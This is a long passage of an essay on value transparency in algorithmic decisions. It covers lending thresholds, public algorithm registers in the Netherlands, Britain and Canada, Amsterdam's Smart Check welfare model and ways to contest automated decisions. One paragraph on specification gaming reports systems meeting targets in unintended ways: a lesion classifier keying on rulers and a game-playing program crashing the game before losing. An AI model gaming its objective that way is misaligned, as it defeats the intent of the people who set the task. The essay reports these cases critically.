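|---|---|---|
| €0 | 9.1% | Refused |
| €382 | 15.0% | On the borderline |
| €1,000 | 23.1% | Accepted |
| €4,500 | 50.0% | Accepted |

The lender expects to lose €325 by lending to this applicant, because it has an 85% chance of earning €500 and a 15% chance of losing €5,000. Whether it should lend to her anyway depends on how much weight it gives to her interests. Improving the model would not settle that, since both answers are based on the same estimate of her risk.

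With its own figures for *G* and *L* in this formula, the invented bank would have accepted the woman with the risk score of 0.23 if it had valued the harm of a wrongful refusal at more than about €195.

The last row of the table describes a lender that trains its system to be right as often as possible and refuses anyone who is more likely than not to default. This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is a value judgement, though the lender may not realise it. The stadium's vendor made the same judgement. If letting in a terrorist were 999 times as bad as turning away a fan, the system should stop anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being a terrorist, and the queues would be much longer.

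Real lenders would struggle to put a figure on *H*. One refused applicant may get a slightly more expensive loan elsewhere, while another may be unable to repair the car she needs for work. The formula also leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower, which should be added to the lender's loss. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant €1,000 and a default costs the borrower €4,000, the threshold falls from 23.1% to 14.3%, and the lender would refuse the applicant with the 15% risk after all. Concern for applicants' interests can therefore also be a reason to refuse a loan.

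### A specimen disclosure

Suppose the lender sets its threshold at 23.1%. A disclosure that follows the five items might look like this, with invented results for two years.

| 1. Value | 2. Meaning | 3. Requirement | 4. Results, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound lending | Income from repaid loans covers losses from defaults. A borrower defaults when a payment is 90 days late. | Fewer than 9.1% of borrowers default | 5.2%, 5.6% |
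| Access to credit | People who would repay can get a loan | The lender refuses no more than 10% of them, estimated from trial loans to a random sample of applicants above the threshold | 8%, 8% |
| Fairness | People who would repay have the same chance of a loan at any age | Wrongful refusals differ by no more than 3 percentage points between age groups, after staff have made the final decisions | 5 points, 6 points (not met) |
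| Human oversight | Staff overrule the score only when they have good reason | Fewer than 23.1% of applicants whom staff accept above the threshold default | 12%, 11% |
| Contestability | Refused applicants can get mistakes corrected quickly | A reviewer decides 95% of appeals within 14 days | 91% (not met), 96% |

> **5. Conflicts and choices.** The lender considered thresholds of 9.1% and 23.1%. It chose the higher one because it counts a wrongful refusal as €1,000 of harm, its estimate of the extra interest a creditworthy person pays elsewhere. Lending to people with risks between the two figures loses money on average, and the lender covers the losses with profits from safer loans. The lender did not count the harm a default does to the borrower. It wrongly refuses applicants under 25 more often than older ones. A separate threshold for them would reduce the gap, but two people with the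 same score would then get different answers. The lender has kept a single threshold and is looking for better data on young people's incomes.

An applicant with a 15% risk can see from this that she got the loan because of the €1,000 estimate. A debt charity could argue that the lender should have included the harm of default, and young applicants could ask why the lender has missed its own fairness requirement two years running. Readers can also look for values that are missing. This lender does not mention privacy, although it probably examines applicants' bank records.

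The disclosure also has drawbacks for the lender. The lender admits to missing two requirements when it could have kept quiet, and shareholders may ask why it makes loans on which it expects to lose money. A less scrupulous lender might choose the higher threshold to gain market share, then work backwards to a figure for *H* that makes the decision look generous.

### Motives and effects

An argument from the philosophy of science distinguishes two kinds of value transparency. Retrospective transparency tells people which values motivated or influenced a choice, while prospective transparency tells them which values the choice's effects are likely to serve. These values can differ even when everyone is honest. For example, a lender may sincerely want to widen access to credit but end up pushing people into debt they cannot repay.

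Retrospective transparency works fairly well for showing how a problem was formulated. If an employer explains why it defined a good employee by sales figures and which alternatives it rejected, outsiders can see that it put reliable measurement ahead of qualities such as teamwork. The developers do not need to recognise the choice as a value judgement, because their account of it gives outsiders most of the evidence they need to identify it as one.

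Value transparency works less well for trade-offs between errors. Developers can state how heavily they weigh false positives against false negatives, but they calculate both from data they assume to be correct. In the hospital case, the developers could truthfully have said they wanted to help the sickest patients and then reported excellent accuracy in predicting costs. Researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with separate evidence of patients' health.

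The difficulty is greater still when a system meets its formal target in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear next to a ruler in the training photographs. A program trained to play a computer game found a bug that let it crash the game just before it lost. In lending, a system that could choose the length of each loan and was rewarded for avoiding defaults in the first year might favour long loans with small instalments, which tend to fail later. Readers could not detect this from the developers' stated motives.

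Prospective transparency suits such cases better, but someone has to discover the effect before anyone can disclose it. That can be hard, since organisations use machine learning partly to find patterns that people would not have thought of.

These limits count more heavily against a statement of motives than against the five items. The fourth item, results from the whole process, already requires some prospective transparency. Organisations can also test for some effects in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method for comparing possible prediction targets. The researchers took a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, 3% of the available data, and labelled it with three candidate targets: active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. They found that this small sample was enough to identify the target that minimised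 the bias. However, they already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues what was wrong with spending as a target, so they knew which groups and targets to compare. The method would be less helpful for a problem that nobody suspected.

Published motives are still useful when a system has unexpected effects, because they provide a standard for judging those effects. A model that classifies lesions by looking for rulers in the photos has failed only if its purpose was to detect cancer. If a lender has publicly said it wants creditworthy people to get loans they can afford, critics can judge the results against that goal when the late defaults begin.

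### Justifying decisions instead of explaining systems

Some philosophers argue that organisations should pursue justifiability instead of transparency. They take transparency to mean openness about how an algorithm reaches its results, and justifiability to mean helping people understand why a particular decision is correct, if it is.

They imagine a man with late-stage cancer whose doctor is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. A decision support system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. If he learned this, he might reject good advice. He needs to hear instead that chemotherapy would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite, and that he sees little point in living longer if he cannot enjoy food with his community. The philosophers propose adding a second model that supplies reasons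 of this kind, even if they played no part in the first model's calculations. The doctor can then check whether the reasons are sound.

They also apply the criticism to design publicity. The doctor can learn from a good track record that the system is usually right, but not what she has overlooked when she and the system disagree about this patient.

The argument is persuasive against relying on technical explanations, but value transparency does not depend on them. It is also much easier to say what makes a decision correct when the decision is supposed to serve the patient and his own priorities determine what is best. A lender and an applicant have conflicting interests. Refusing the applicant with the 15% risk is correct if a wrongful refusal is counted as no loss and incorrect if it is counted as a €1,000 loss. A second model could write a plausible justification for either decision,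 and the applicant could not evaluate it without knowing which value the lender had chosen.

The philosophers' banking example supports the same conclusion. A bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 on the grounds that the minimum is 720, but it applies a minimum of 660 to similar white applicants. Either minimum would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a loan officer who looks at one case at a time notices nothing wrong. The philosophers would rely on regular audits to check whether the stated reasons are consistent. That would work, but if the bank had also published its minimum, the applicant could have compared it with the reason he received and had grounds to complain without waiting for an audit.

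They are right that publishing the rule is not enough to tell someone why it led to a refusal in her case. The five items deliberately cover the system as a whole. If a lender published them but gave applicants no individual reasons, most people could not tell whether it had applied its values correctly in their case.

### Who decides which values count

A lender can disclose that it values a wrongful refusal at €1,000 without giving anyone else a say in the figure. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk (2025) addresses this imbalance of power in the public sector. She argues that technical transparency often transfers power to experts, because ordinary citizens and even officials need someone to interpret the information. Many of these experts work for the companies that build the systems.

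Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. The county was unusually open, publishing much of the data and methodology and commissioning outside evaluations and an ethics review. Academics then disagreed about whether the tool increased racial disparities. But according to her, county officials never explained their goals and trade-offs in a public forum where the families most affected could respond.

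She proposes "system-level justification". Officials would have to defend what the system optimises, how well it does so and how it redistributes benefits and burdens across society. They would appeal to standards that citizens have settled through politics, and citizens could question them and impose consequences.

Pamuk's most successful case is the algorithm the UK government used to award A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel the 2020 exams. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the grade distribution close to that of earlier years. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil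 servant at the Department for Education resigned. Pamuk thinks that the algorithm broke no law and that the public judged it by a political idea of fairness between state and private schools.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the government's explanation. A whole year group received its grades at the same time and could easily compare them, so there might well have been protests without it. People who are refused a loan, or whose benefit payment arrives late, usually find out alone and have no obvious way to find one another. A published account of the trade-offs may matter more to them, because it could be the only sign that others are in the same position, though it is also less likely to lead to a protest.

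The five items already include much of what Pamuk wants officials to justify, and Loi and colleagues also intended their disclosures to help the public debate and revise a system's design. They disagree mainly about what has to happen after publication. Pamuk accepts that justification empowers people only if the public is engaged and has an effective way to sanction officials. No form of disclosure can create these conditions, but even where they exist, citizens still need to know what the officials chose.

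Her objection is stronger against a benefits agency than against a lender. A refused borrower can try another bank, but a claimant has nowhere else to apply, and the agency acts in the name of the citizens it makes decisions about. Even so, political control would not guarantee claimants a fair threshold. Voters who suspect that fraud is widespread might give almost no weight to the harm of a wrongful refusal, especially if they never expect to claim a benefit themselves. Pamuk regards political scrutiny as a supplement to court challenges over people's rights, and outvoted claimants would have to rely on the courts.

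## Where value choices are published and how complete the records are

Public bodies in the Netherlands, Britain and Canada publish online records of the algorithms they use. Private lenders have no equivalent register. None of the standard forms covers all five items of value-based transparency, and organisations often leave the most revealing fields empty.

### What organisations have to disclose

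The Dutch government opened its national Algorithm Register in 2022. By June 2026 it contained 1,450 descriptions of algorithms, up from 1,034 eleven months earlier, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Some of these organisations had published nothing, and towns such as Gouda had not joined. In each description, the organisation gives the algorithm's goal, the considerations for and against using it, the role of staff, how risks are managed and any impact assessments. The form has no field for the fairness measure the organisation chose or for how people can appeal.

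No Dutch law requires registration. In September 2025 the responsible state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a legal duty was not yet appropriate. He pointed instead to ministries' promises to register their high-risk systems by the end of that year (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and more detailed information for experts (Universidad de los Andes, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*). Organisations explain the tool's benefits, the alternatives they considered, how staff use the output and how someone can appeal, but they do not have to set out conflicts between values. Records became compulsory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public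 agencies that work at some distance from ministers. Local councils can choose whether to take part. By April 2026 organisations had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires Canadian federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate all or part of a decision about a member of the public. They must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. Of the public-sector forms, the assessment comes closest to the fifth item, because departments have to describe any trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. A department's answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. At the top two, a human must make the final decision.

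Model cards are voluntary. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommends a further document, the fairness position statement, in which developers name the fairness measure they chose and explain why in plain language. The government forms leave out this information. The statement is also voluntary, and nobody knows how many exist because there is no register of them.

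The EU AI Act has the most demanding rules, but most of the resulting documents will not be public. The developer of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring or deciding on benefits, must write technical documentation that states what the system optimises and which technical trade-offs the developer made to comply with the Act. Only regulators and official assessors are entitled to read it. Public bodies and lenders that use such systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, including the risks to the people affected and the arrangements for complaints, and send the results to a regulator. Public authorities must add a summary to a public EU database, but private lenders need not.

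These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That summer the EU adopted an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed part of the timetable and simplified documentation for small businesses, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. In the negotiations, both Parliament and the member states had backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as credit scoring. The law also lets organisations use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. This could provide data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which fairness reports often lack.

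| Instrument | Value choices to state | Appeal route | Who can read it | Compulsory | Records in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | Goal, considerations for and against | No | Anyone | Not by law | 1,450 |
| UK standard | Purpose, benefits, alternatives | Yes | Anyone | For central government | 125 |
| Canadian assessment | Reasons for automating, trade-offs with clients' interests | Yes | Anyone | For federal departments | A few dozen |
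| Model card | Intended use, threshold, results by group | No | Anyone, if published | No | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Fairness position statement | Fairness measure and the reasons for it | No | Anyone, if published | No | Unknown |
| AI Act technical documentation | What the system optimises, technical trade-offs | No | Regulators | Once the duty applies | None required yet |
| AI Act rights assessment | Risks to the people affected | Yes | Regulators, plus a public summary from public bodies | Once the duty applies | None required yet |

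### What the records leave out

In 2026 the Dutch government's own auditors examined 37 register entries from ten national organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the administrative fields were almost always in order, but that organisations listed almost only advantages under "considerations". The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

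Critics of registers say that organisations write their entries to look good, and a list of considerations with no disadvantages supports that criticism. But some of the gaps may be unintentional. In a companion study of eight organisations, the auditors found that six had barely heard of the government's guidance on algorithms, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. An organisation that has never measured whether its system works has no results to publish, even if it wants to be candid.

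Amsterdam's entry on a model for finding illegal holiday rentals is long and careful but lacks results. In the April 2024 version, the city explained that it had studied how complex the model could be before it overfitted, meaning that it matched past cases closely but did badly on new ones. The city gave no figure for accuracy on new cases. It named SHAP, a technique that shows staff which data raised or lowered a suspicion, but did not report whether staff made better decisions with it. In experiments, other researchers have found only marginal improvements from SHAP. The city also promised further research on discrimination using a software toolkit that offers several conflicting fairness measures, but it did not say which one it would use.

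This entry was the main example, in the argument for value-based transparency, of a disclosure that describes the process but not the outcomes. The criticism is fair, although the city disclosed much more than most organisations do. A resident could learn that officials had considered discrimination, but she would have to trust that they had found the results acceptable.

Other systems never appear in a register. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) estimated that the Dutch register covered only 2% of government algorithms after two years. Any such percentage depends on a guess about how many algorithms the government uses. The register has roughly doubled in size since then, but important systems are still missing. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of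 childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. The agency had still not registered the algorithm in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

That algorithm's stated goal is to help parents, but the Dutch Court of Audit warned in 2025 that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents would want to know that before deciding whether to accept an adviser. Dutch parents have particular reason to be wary, because officials had earlier wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare benefit fraud, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) recounts.

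Making publication compulsory seems to increase the number of records. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 British records in January 2025 and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The government later committed to publishing a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025, and says it did so by the end of that year. This excludes tools used by the departments' associated public bodies and any tools the departments themselves overlooked.

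A legal duty to publish does less to improve the quality of what is published. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers reported that many of the statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

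Canada's form also gives departments an incentive to answer favourably. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about its precautions can cut the system's risk score by 15%. A system that scores 52% for risk is just above the line where a human must make the final decision. With enough precautions, its score falls to about 44%, and the department may automate the decision fully. The precautions may well justify this, but the department itself reports them. The published assessments also cover few of the tools in use. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University released a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then, although many of the tools did not need one.

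Voluntary model cards have similar gaps. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, looked at about 75,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that fewer than half had a card. Developers usually described how they had trained the model but were much less likely to fill in the sections on limitations and evaluation.

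### Trade secrets and gaming

A company that sells scoring models may fear that competitors will copy them if it publishes the inputs and their weights. Value transparency requires disclosing much less. For example, a competitor learns little about building a credit model from knowing that a lender counts a wrongful refusal as €1,000 of harm.

The lender has a legitimate reason to keep secret its profit on a repaid loan and its loss on a default, since together they reveal its margins. It could withhold both and publish only its threshold and the value it places on a wrongful refusal. A rival could not work out the two withheld figures, because one equation does not determine two unknowns. The public could not check the lender's arithmetic either, so a regulator would have to do it.

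Public bodies can use contracts to address secrecy about the software they buy. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems. The Netherlands has a more basic problem with responsibility for registering purchased algorithms. Gemeente.nu reports that five of the ten audited organisations had no process for registering them, and that it is not always clear whether the developer or the user should do so.

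Officials also worry that people will use published information to evade checks. The Dutch justice and asylum ministries identified 32 algorithms and AI systems that they had to publish, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. In exceptional cases, where registration would harm an interest such as criminal investigation, they share only what they consider safe and keep an internal record of the rest.

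The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold some inputs. If an agency announced that it flags claims with no phone number, fraudsters would add one. It is a weaker reason to withhold inputs that applicants cannot easily fake, such as income that an employer confirms. It hardly applies to the goal, the fairness measure or the error rates, because nobody can avoid a flag by knowing how often the agency wrongly flags people over 55. Even the threshold is of little use to a fraudster who cannot calculate his own score. An agency that refuses to publish anything because of gaming therefore also withholds value choices that it could safely disclose.

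### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check, a model for deciding which applications for social assistance to investigate. The city gave journalists the code and documentation in response to a public records request, and later ran their tests on applicants' data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts this with Rotterdam, which said it had never run code to test whether a similar model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

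In Amsterdam a caseworker screens every application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

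The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model that show why the choice of fairness measure mattered.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
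|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the measure in the last row as too focused on the model's efficiency.

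That choice is defensible, but it can leave applicants who had nothing to investigate at greater risk in one group than in the other, which the city might not have wanted. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the city wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet its own standard exactly. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would then have a 37% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

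Before the model went live, the city tested it on real applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

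The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to applicants of Western nationality and less to those of non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for the remaining cases. This weakened the link in the data between errors and characteristics common among migrants, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

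Parents who cared for children full-time were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not tested for. Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong, because the measures conflict but improving one does not always worsen another. It did here because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable, and removing wrongful flags made them more reliable still.

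In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The number of investigations went up instead of down, and the model was no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed one. The threshold for flagging an application was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have corrected the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain a new pattern of bias. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

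A more favourable official account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' account is more convincing because they published the figures behind it. According to the journalists, however, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither account could compare the two methods over the same months.

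"Inconclusive" may be the right description of the pilot's results on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the model treated both alike. The real numbers may have been more decisive, but a pilot of this size could easily leave the question open. Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

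The tests established that the first model had put a heavier burden on migrants, that reweighting had removed most of that difference in the test data, and that the pilot had failed to reduce investigations. A better pilot could also have shown whether the new bias was real. In March 2022, before any of these tests, the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to abandon the project, and no pilot could have answered its main objections.

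The council had three objections. It thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, and disproportionate to process so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables, which dealt with part of the first objection, but they could not resolve the other two by improving the model. At 3%, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have included about 50 fraudulent ones, and someone has to decide whether finding them justifies scoring everyone else. The city would reply that many more applications contain honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody notices them.

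De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve. But its members also asked the practical question of whether the model would help or harm them, and the city's most concrete promise, fewer investigations, turned out to be wrong. The elected city council had even less influence on the design. It learned of the pilot only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of development.

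Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that even if reweighting made the model fair to migrants as a whole, it might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and so on for ever smaller groups. He is right that no test can cover every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure. Whether that should rule out a model depends on the alternative, and caseworkers may have the same hidden biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping Smart Check meant returning to a process that the city's own test had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

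Little of this history appears in the national Algorithm Register. Its entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was edited in September 2025, nearly two years after the project ended, and lists the model as out of use. Under "considerations" it still gives three advantages and no disadvantages. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do, is better at finding cases that need investigation, and reduces unnecessary investigations. The entry omits the threshold, the fairness measure, the pilot's results, the Participation Council's objections and the reason the city stopped the project.

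## What can show that a decision is wrong

Even a complete register entry describes only the system. An applicant who wants her refusal reversed has to persuade a reviewer that the bank was wrong about her. Nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received, but Freiesleben and colleagues have worked out formally what she could show instead.

### Accurate, warranted and actual decisions

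Their formulas use an applicant's chance of repayment. The table restates them using the risk of default (one minus that chance), with *t* as the threshold.

| Decision | The bank refuses the applicant if |
|---|---|
| Accurate | she would default |
| Warranted | *r*(*x*) > *t* |
| Actual | *r̂*(*x̃*) > *t* |

The applicant's true data are *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the share of people with those data who default. The bank knows neither for certain and has only the data on file, *x̃*, and its model's estimate of the risk, *r̂*. Freiesleben and colleagues call the accurate decision "normatively correct" and the warranted one "epistemically correct".

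A warranted refusal is often inaccurate. Of every 100 people the invented bank refuses at a default risk of 0.23, 77 would repay. An applicant who insists she is one of the 77 may well be right, but she has given the bank no way to tell her apart from the 23 who would not. An unwarranted refusal can also be accurate. If the bank refuses a woman because of somebody else's debt, she might have defaulted anyway, but the bank had no good reason to think so.

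Both standards hold the bank to its own principles. If it lends to people whose risk is no higher than 0.20, it should reverse a refusal once an applicant shows that her true data put her within that limit. Freiesleben and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because most disputes are negotiated out of court.

### Incorrect data

The woman whose file includes a stranger's debt has the simplest case. Suppose the model gives her a risk score of 0.23 with the debt and 0.12 without it. If the model is correct, her true data warrant a loan, so the refusal was unwarranted. The bank can hardly dispute that the model is correct without casting doubt on all its other decisions.

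She has to prove that the debt isn't hers and that removing it changes the result. If her score fell only to 0.21, the bank should correct its file but could still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let applicants test this by entering a limited number of alternative values and seeing the model's estimate for each.

She also needs to know what is in the file. Applicants usually know only what they entered themselves, but mistakes can come from duplicate entries in a credit history or from court records about someone with the same name. EU data protection law arguably already entitles people to this kind of evidence.

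### Relevant facts the system left out

A second borrower has an accurate file and a risk score of 0.26. He also has a signed contract for a permanent job that starts next month, but the application form has no field for it. The data the bank asked for warrant refusing him, but may no longer do so once the contract is added. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if considering it would reverse the decision. They compare it to the drafts and handwritten notes that a student might present after a professor accuses her of cheating.

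Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be. A score of 0.26 means the odds of default are 0.26 to 0.74, or about 0.35. The bank's threshold of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25. So the contract is strong enough evidence if, among people whose other data match his, those who repay are at least 1.4 times as likely to have such a contract as those who default. An applicant with a score of 0.60 would need evidence that is six times as common among those who repay.

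The bank probably has too few records of such contracts to do this calculation. The applicant then has to explain why the contract lowers his risk enough, and the two sides negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank should be most open to new evidence when its model predicts poorly or its prediction about the person is uncertain.

Applicants may also need expert knowledge to recognise which facts matter. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's model that predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is generally reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can challenge the prediction only if he understands how his diet, his illness and fatigue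 are related.

Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have to explain why a decision maker should consider additional evidence. They also offer a theorem that if a bank makes the best possible use of its data, giving it more data will not increase its expected number of inaccurate decisions.

As stated, the theorem holds only if both kinds of mistake count equally, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The invented bank's threshold is 0.20 because a default costs it €4,000 and a repaid loan earns it €1,000. Suppose 100 applicants each have a risk of 0.16. The bank accepts them all, and 16 default. New information then divides them into 50 people with a risk of 0.24 and 50 with a risk of 0.08. The bank now refuses the riskier 50, of whom 38 would have repaid, and accepts the other 50, of whom 4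 default. Its mistakes rise from 16 to 42, while its expected profit rises from €20,000 to €30,000. More evidence never increases the bank's expected cost from mistakes, but it can increase the number of people the bank wrongly refuses.

Appeals avoid this problem because only refused applicants submit new evidence, so it cannot cause anyone to lose a loan. But the evidence is then one-sided, because the man with the new contract appeals while an accepted borrower who has just lost her job keeps quiet. A reviewer also has to consider what an applicant might have left out.

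Appeals cannot correct every inaccurate refusal. For example, an applicant may have nothing in her favour when she applies for a loan, but later win the lottery and be able to repay it.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Two models can produce the same fairness report while refusing different people. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as a ground for appeal. Developers choose a type of model for good reasons, but they set other details by convention. Some details are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. Repeating the process with different choices produces many models that perform about equally well.

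Suppose the bank refuses a third borrower, then trains 100 such models and finds that 62 would refuse her and 38 would grant the loan. Her data warrant only one of the two decisions. If that is the loan, 62 models are wrong, and if it is the refusal, 38 are wrong. So a randomly drawn model has at least about a 38% chance of making an unwarranted decision about her.

This result depends on her data being correct and on the bank's model being, in effect, a random draw from the same process as the comparison models, so that the bank has no good reason to think it better than the others. The bank must also draw the comparison models at random, without regard to her case. Even then, 100 models give only an estimate, and the true share that would grant the loan could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

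The chance that her refusal is unwarranted could be lower than 38%, because that figure describes a random model before anyone knows its decision and includes models that wrongly grant loans. Suppose the models split 62 to 38 on each of 1,000 applicants, and the majority decides 900 of them correctly. If the bank draws a model at random for each applicant, the expected results are as follows.

| | Refused | Accepted |
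|---|---|---|
| Data warrant a refusal | 558 | 342 |
| Data warrant a loan | 62 | 38 |

The bank makes 404 unwarranted decisions, which is consistent with the theorem, but most of them are loans it should not have made. Only 62 of its 620 refusals (10%) are unwarranted. If the majority were right only half the time, half the refusals would be unwarranted. One cannot tell from the split between the models which of these situations the bank is in.

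Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between models as evidence that can justify a reversal. The theorem alone is too weak to support that, but it gives the bank a reason to review the case. The bank's next step should depend on why the models disagree. If all their estimates lie between 0.19 and 0.21, they roughly agree about the borrower's risk, and the loan is close to breaking even. At a risk of 0.21, the bank would expect to lose only €50, so it could give her the benefit of the doubt at little cost. If the estimates range from 0.05 to 0.60, the bank knows little about people like her and should ask for more information.

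### What explanation methods can prove

Training 100 models is expensive, and companies may not want to let applicants query them. Explanations of a single decision are easier to provide, and many researchers have assumed that they help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common methods for producing these explanations. With each method, an explanation becomes useful for an appeal when it conflicts with a rule of thumb about lending, but these rules have exceptions.

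| Method | What it tells the applicant | Rule of thumb it may contradict | An exception to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have reversed the decision | Very similar people should get the same decision | One applicant is 17 and the other is 18 |
| LIME | Which facts raise or lower the estimated risk in cases like hers | A higher income should not increase the risk | Some very high incomes come from unstable self-employment |
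| Anchors | A set of facts that almost always leads to this decision in cases like hers | A very high salary is enough to justify a loan | The applicant also has large debts |

A model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. In a LIME analysis, a larger request also improved the applicant's chances. If asking for more money should never help, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two amounts. But the mistake could be accepting the larger request, in which case the refusal was warranted.

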